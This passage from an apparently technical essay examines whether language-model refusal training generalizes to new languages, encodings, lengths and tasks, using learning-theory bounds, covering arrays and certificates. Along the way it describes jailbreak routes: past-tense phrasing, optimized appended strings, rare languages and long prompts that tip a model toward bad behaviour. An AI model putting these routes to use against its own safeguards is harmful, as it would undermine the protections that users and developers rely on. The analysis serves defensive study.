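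For a real language model, we can easily measure the source error with labelled test prompts. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence without such labels, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. But a classifier can easily tell English from Swahili or plain text from Base64. If the candidate rules include everything a large network could compute, some pair of them will agree on all English prompts and disagree on all Swahili prompts. Then ½*d* is 1, and the bound gives no information.

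Restricting the candidates to thresholds on a harmfulness score avoids this, but the estimate needs many prompts. Even for a single threshold, using 10,000 unlabelled prompts per domain adds about 0.19 to the limit at 95% confidence.

Estimating *λ* requires labelled examples from both domains. A developer could train one model on both and use its total error as an upper estimate, but that takes the data that transfer was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers also can't assume that *λ* is small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that methods which make two domains look alike inside a network also change *λ*. Suppose such a method erased the difference between a user's message and a tool result. The model should follow a harmless instruction in the user's message but not in the tool result, so any rule that didn't take the source into account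 would get one of them wrong, and *λ* for those instructions would be at least 1.

The theory is more encouraging about small amounts of target data. If training gives weight *w* to errors in the target domain and 1 − *w* to errors in the source domain, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most

(1 − *w*)(½*d* + *λ*).

For language A, putting 80% of the weight on the target examples reduces this difference from 0.5 to 0.1. But chance has more influence when most of the weight is on a few examples. The best weight therefore depends on how much the domains differ and how much data each has.

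### Counting cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, take a different approach and divide the space of possible examples into *K* cells. They call a learning algorithm robust if the trained model's loss, its penalty for a wrong response, differs by at most *ε* between a training example and any new example in the same cell. Suppose that the loss is never above *M* and that the *n* training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gap between average loss on future inputs and average loss in training is at most

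*ε* + *M*√((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*).

The square root comes from uncertainty about how often inputs fall into each cell. More cells mean more frequencies to estimate, so *n* has to grow roughly in proportion to *K*. With *M* = 1, *ε* = 0, a gap of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives these totals:

| Cells | Training examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,000 |
| 5 (one feature with five values) | about 5,200 |
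| 15,625 (six features with five values each) | about 8.7 million |
| 31,250 (the same, with harmful and harmless requests in separate cells) | about 17.3 million |

Even these cells may be too coarse. Past-tense requests bypassed refusals more often when they concerned hacking than harassment, so one cell for all harmful past-tense requests wouldn't have a uniform loss. Dividing the cells by subject as well would multiply their number again.

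These totals are sufficient for the guarantee, but good results can be achieved with fewer examples. With a single cell and *ε* = 0, the model has the same loss on every input, so one example would be enough to measure its average loss exactly, yet the formula gives about 3,000. In practice, the past-tense repair needed only 394 refusals, and refusal carried over to 16 languages without any new training examples in them.

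A bigger obstacle is that the theorem requires training and future inputs to come from the same distribution. It doesn't apply to a held-out language, which has zero probability in the training distribution. Rare inputs get little protection even when training includes them. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request in a long Swahili document, a model that answers all of them adds only 0.001 to its average loss, well within the permitted gap of 0.05. The model can therefore stay within that gap and still answer every request from an attacker who sends only such prompts.

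*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) replaces *K* with the number of cells that actually occur in the training sample, apart from a logarithmic factor. If a sample fell into only 25 of the 15,625 cells, the new formula would require about 800,000 examples for the same gap and confidence, less than a tenth of the older total. The formula would require about 500 million examples if the sample reached all 15,625 cells. The improvement depends on most inputs having a few common forms, and the formula still assumes that future inputs follow the same pattern.

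### Covering pairs and triples

Developers can include many interactions without including every combination. With six features of five values each, 25 well-chosen combinations contain every pair of values, and 125 contain every triple. Software testers call such a set a covering array.

To build the smaller one, number the values of each feature from 0 to 4, with 0 for the plain form. Choose two numbers *a* and *b* from the same range and give the six features the values

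*b*, *a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b*, *a* + 4*b*,

subtracting 5 as often as necessary to return to the range. For example, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 give 3, 2, 0, 3, 1, 4. There are 25 ways to choose *a* and *b*. Any two of the six values determine both numbers, so every pair of values for any two features appears exactly once. A similar rule with three chosen numbers produces the 125 combinations.

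With 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests in each combination, covering all pairs takes 2,500 examples and covering all triples takes 12,500, compared with about 1.6 million for including every combination.

Whether the smaller sets are enough depends on how many features must combine to cause a failure. If a model fails whenever a request is both long and in Swahili, one of the 25 combinations will contain that pair. Even the 125 could miss a failure that requires four particular values. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that combined changes to a prompt defeated one model's refusals in more categories of harm than a single change did, and that two changes could be as effective as three.

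Covering arrays also have drawbacks. In the construction above, 24 of the 25 combinations change five features at once, so the model may not understand the request. When a test finds a failure, developers can't tell which of the five changes caused it, so they would still need to test each change by itself.

When used for training, the array guarantees only that certain combinations of changes appear in the data. No theorem here shows that a model trained on every pair of changes will refuse a request that combines three.

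### A theorem about length

Covering arrays still require examples of every value, which is impractical for input length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding et al., 2025) offers a result that extends to lengths not used in training. The attacks it studies append an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. Longer strings give the attacker more options, but training on them takes more compute because the developer has to search for them too.

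Their bound on the error after training depends on the ratio

√*M*_test / *M*_train,

where *M*_train is the length of the strings in training and *M*_test is the length in the attack. Doubling the training length from 20 to 40 tokens keeps this ratio the same for attacks four times as long. The training length therefore has to grow only with the square root of the attack length.

The proof concerns a one-layer transformer that lacks the usual nonlinear steps and predicts numbers from examples in its prompt. It doesn't cover refusal, so Fu and colleagues also trained five open language models to refuse requests with optimized strings attached. Training on 20-token strings reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% for strings of up to 120 tokens, and attacks generally succeeded more often as the ratio rose.

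This is good evidence that protection transfers across lengths for one kind of attack. It doesn't show that a model trained on short requests will refuse after 100,000 tokens of fiction, since fiction isn't optimized to defeat refusal and may cause failures in another way. The result also relies on a connection between short strings and long ones, and languages have no comparable scale on which training at one point would protect the points beyond it.

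### Why new tasks are a different problem

Agents have to handle new tasks as well as new forms of input. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, ask whether safe behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to do them. Their theory uses a standard problem from control engineering, in which a system's state changes according to

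*x*_{t+1} = *Ax*_t + *Bu*_t + *Dw*_t.

The controller observes the state *x* and chooses an action *u*, while *w* is a disturbance such as wind. A task is a matrix *Q* that specifies which departures from the desired state to penalize. The unsafe controller does best under random disturbances that average zero, and the safe one does best when the disturbances are as harmful as possible within a fixed limit.

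Slutzky and colleagues compare how sharply the two controllers change with the task. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it. A rule with a high constant is generally harder to learn from a limited set of tasks, because two similar tasks can require very different actions. They prove that the safe controller's constant is at least

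*α*³ / (‖*A*‖(2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖))

times the unsafe controller's. The norms ‖·‖ measure the size of each matrix, *R* sets the cost of actions, and *α* is a number up to 1 that describes how well the matrices line up. If *α*, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖*A*‖). It is about 17 when ‖*A*‖ is 0.01 but only 0.83 when ‖*A*‖ is 0.2, so in the second case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. The proof also requires several matrices to be symmetric and to give the same product in either order. In simulations, the safe controller's constant was consistently higher even when these conditions didn't hold.

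Two further experiments used neural networks. In the first, a network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, to different target positions. It imitated a teacher that ignored safety, avoided forbidden regions, or was prepared for the worst disturbances. In the second, a small Llama model learned customer-management tasks, such as creating an account record, by imitating GPT-5.2, whose prompt either included or omitted safety requirements such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the error in imitating each teacher, and the units differ between the two experiments.

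| Experiment and teacher | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer management, without safety requirements | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer management, with safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-management model imitated both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. Its error was higher on unseen tasks than on familiar ones, by 7% with the ordinary teacher and 57% with the safe one. These figures measure how far the models' actions were from the teacher's, not how many were unsafe, so they don't show how much harm the models would do. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, and an agent that learned from the consequences of its own actions might generalize differently.

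The right action changes with the task, so tasks aren't surface features. For example, a drone must take a different route when its target moves behind an obstacle. But the right response to a harmful request is the same in English and Swahili. The ideal rule doesn't change along a surface feature, so its Lipschitz constant there is zero. This theory therefore gives no reason why refusal should be hard to extend to a new language. The theory could matter for tool use, where an agent may encounter an unfamiliar task and an unfamiliar form of input together.

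### Certificates and the inputs they cover

A certificate is a proven limit on how often a particular system will fail. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) provides certificates for judge models, not for a chat model's own refusals.

PAC-Bayes theory limits the error on new inputs by combining the training error with a penalty for complexity. Lamb and colleagues measure complexity as the number of bits, *b*, needed to write down the changes that fine-tuning made. In a simpler bound of the same kind,

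error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*).

The changes to one 8-billion-parameter judge fit into 80 bits after compression. At 95% confidence, the penalty for 80 bits is about 0.19 with the 792 examples in the smallest benchmark and 0.01 with the 300,567 in the largest. The certificates themselves use a tighter formula. On the largest benchmark, their upper limits on the five judges' error rates range from 16.9% to 22.6%. An ordinary fine-tuning method needed at least 800,000 bits on that benchmark, and its certified upper limit was 100%.

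The certificates hold only while the prompt distribution and the system that writes the replies stay fixed, including the system's weights, system prompt and method of choosing words. Lamb and colleagues allow the distribution to include adversarial prompts and conversations, but the guarantee no longer applies if users start writing in a language that was absent from the certification data. The guarantee also concerns average error, so a judge could fail on every Swahili prompt and still be certified if Swahili prompts were rare.

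Another kind of certificate covers small changes to a prompt. SmoothLLM, a defence against optimized strings, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. Its original guarantee holds only if an attack always stops working once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this condition, requiring only that the attack stop working with high probability.

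Majority voting helps when the model refuses most of the altered copies. If the model refuses each of nine copies with an independent probability of 80%, the vote results in a refusal 98% of the time. But a past-tense question can still get an answer after a few spelling mistakes are added. If the model refuses each copy only 20% of the time, the vote results in a refusal 2% of the time, so voting makes the failure worse. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that SmoothLLM's guarantees cover variations in the input but not the intent behind it.

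### A limit on what training can guarantee

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions some prompt will always bring out bad behaviour. They describe a model's output as a mixture,

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊,

where *P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the first before any prompt. The model treats a prompt as evidence about which component is at work. If the prompt is text that *P*₋ would typically write, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of *P*₋ by about *e*^*β*, where *β* measures how easy it is to tell the components apart.

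A prompt of about

(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences is then enough to bring the model's average behaviour within *ε* of the badly behaved component's limit, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/*α*) at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20. With *ε* = 0.1, these ranges give prompts of roughly one to seven sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9/*β* sentences, or less than one and a half.

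In a conversation, the required text is longer because the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component. A strict limit on prompt length could therefore help in theory, but the estimates suggest the limit would have to be very low.

The result depends on how well the mixture describes a real model. The bad component must have some weight, remain bad after every possible prompt, and stay distinguishable from the good one as the text grows. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components from a model, so they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins, and they tested traits such as agreeableness rather than refusal. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions, arguing that jailbreaks remain possible because safety training fails to concentrate a model's output on safe responses.

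If the assumptions hold, training on more surface features can make bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. But the theorem shows only that some harmful prompt exists. The prompt in the proof is text that the badly behaved component would write, so it changes the content of the input, not just its form. The theorem does not show whether a model could refuse the same request equally well in every language, encoding and length.
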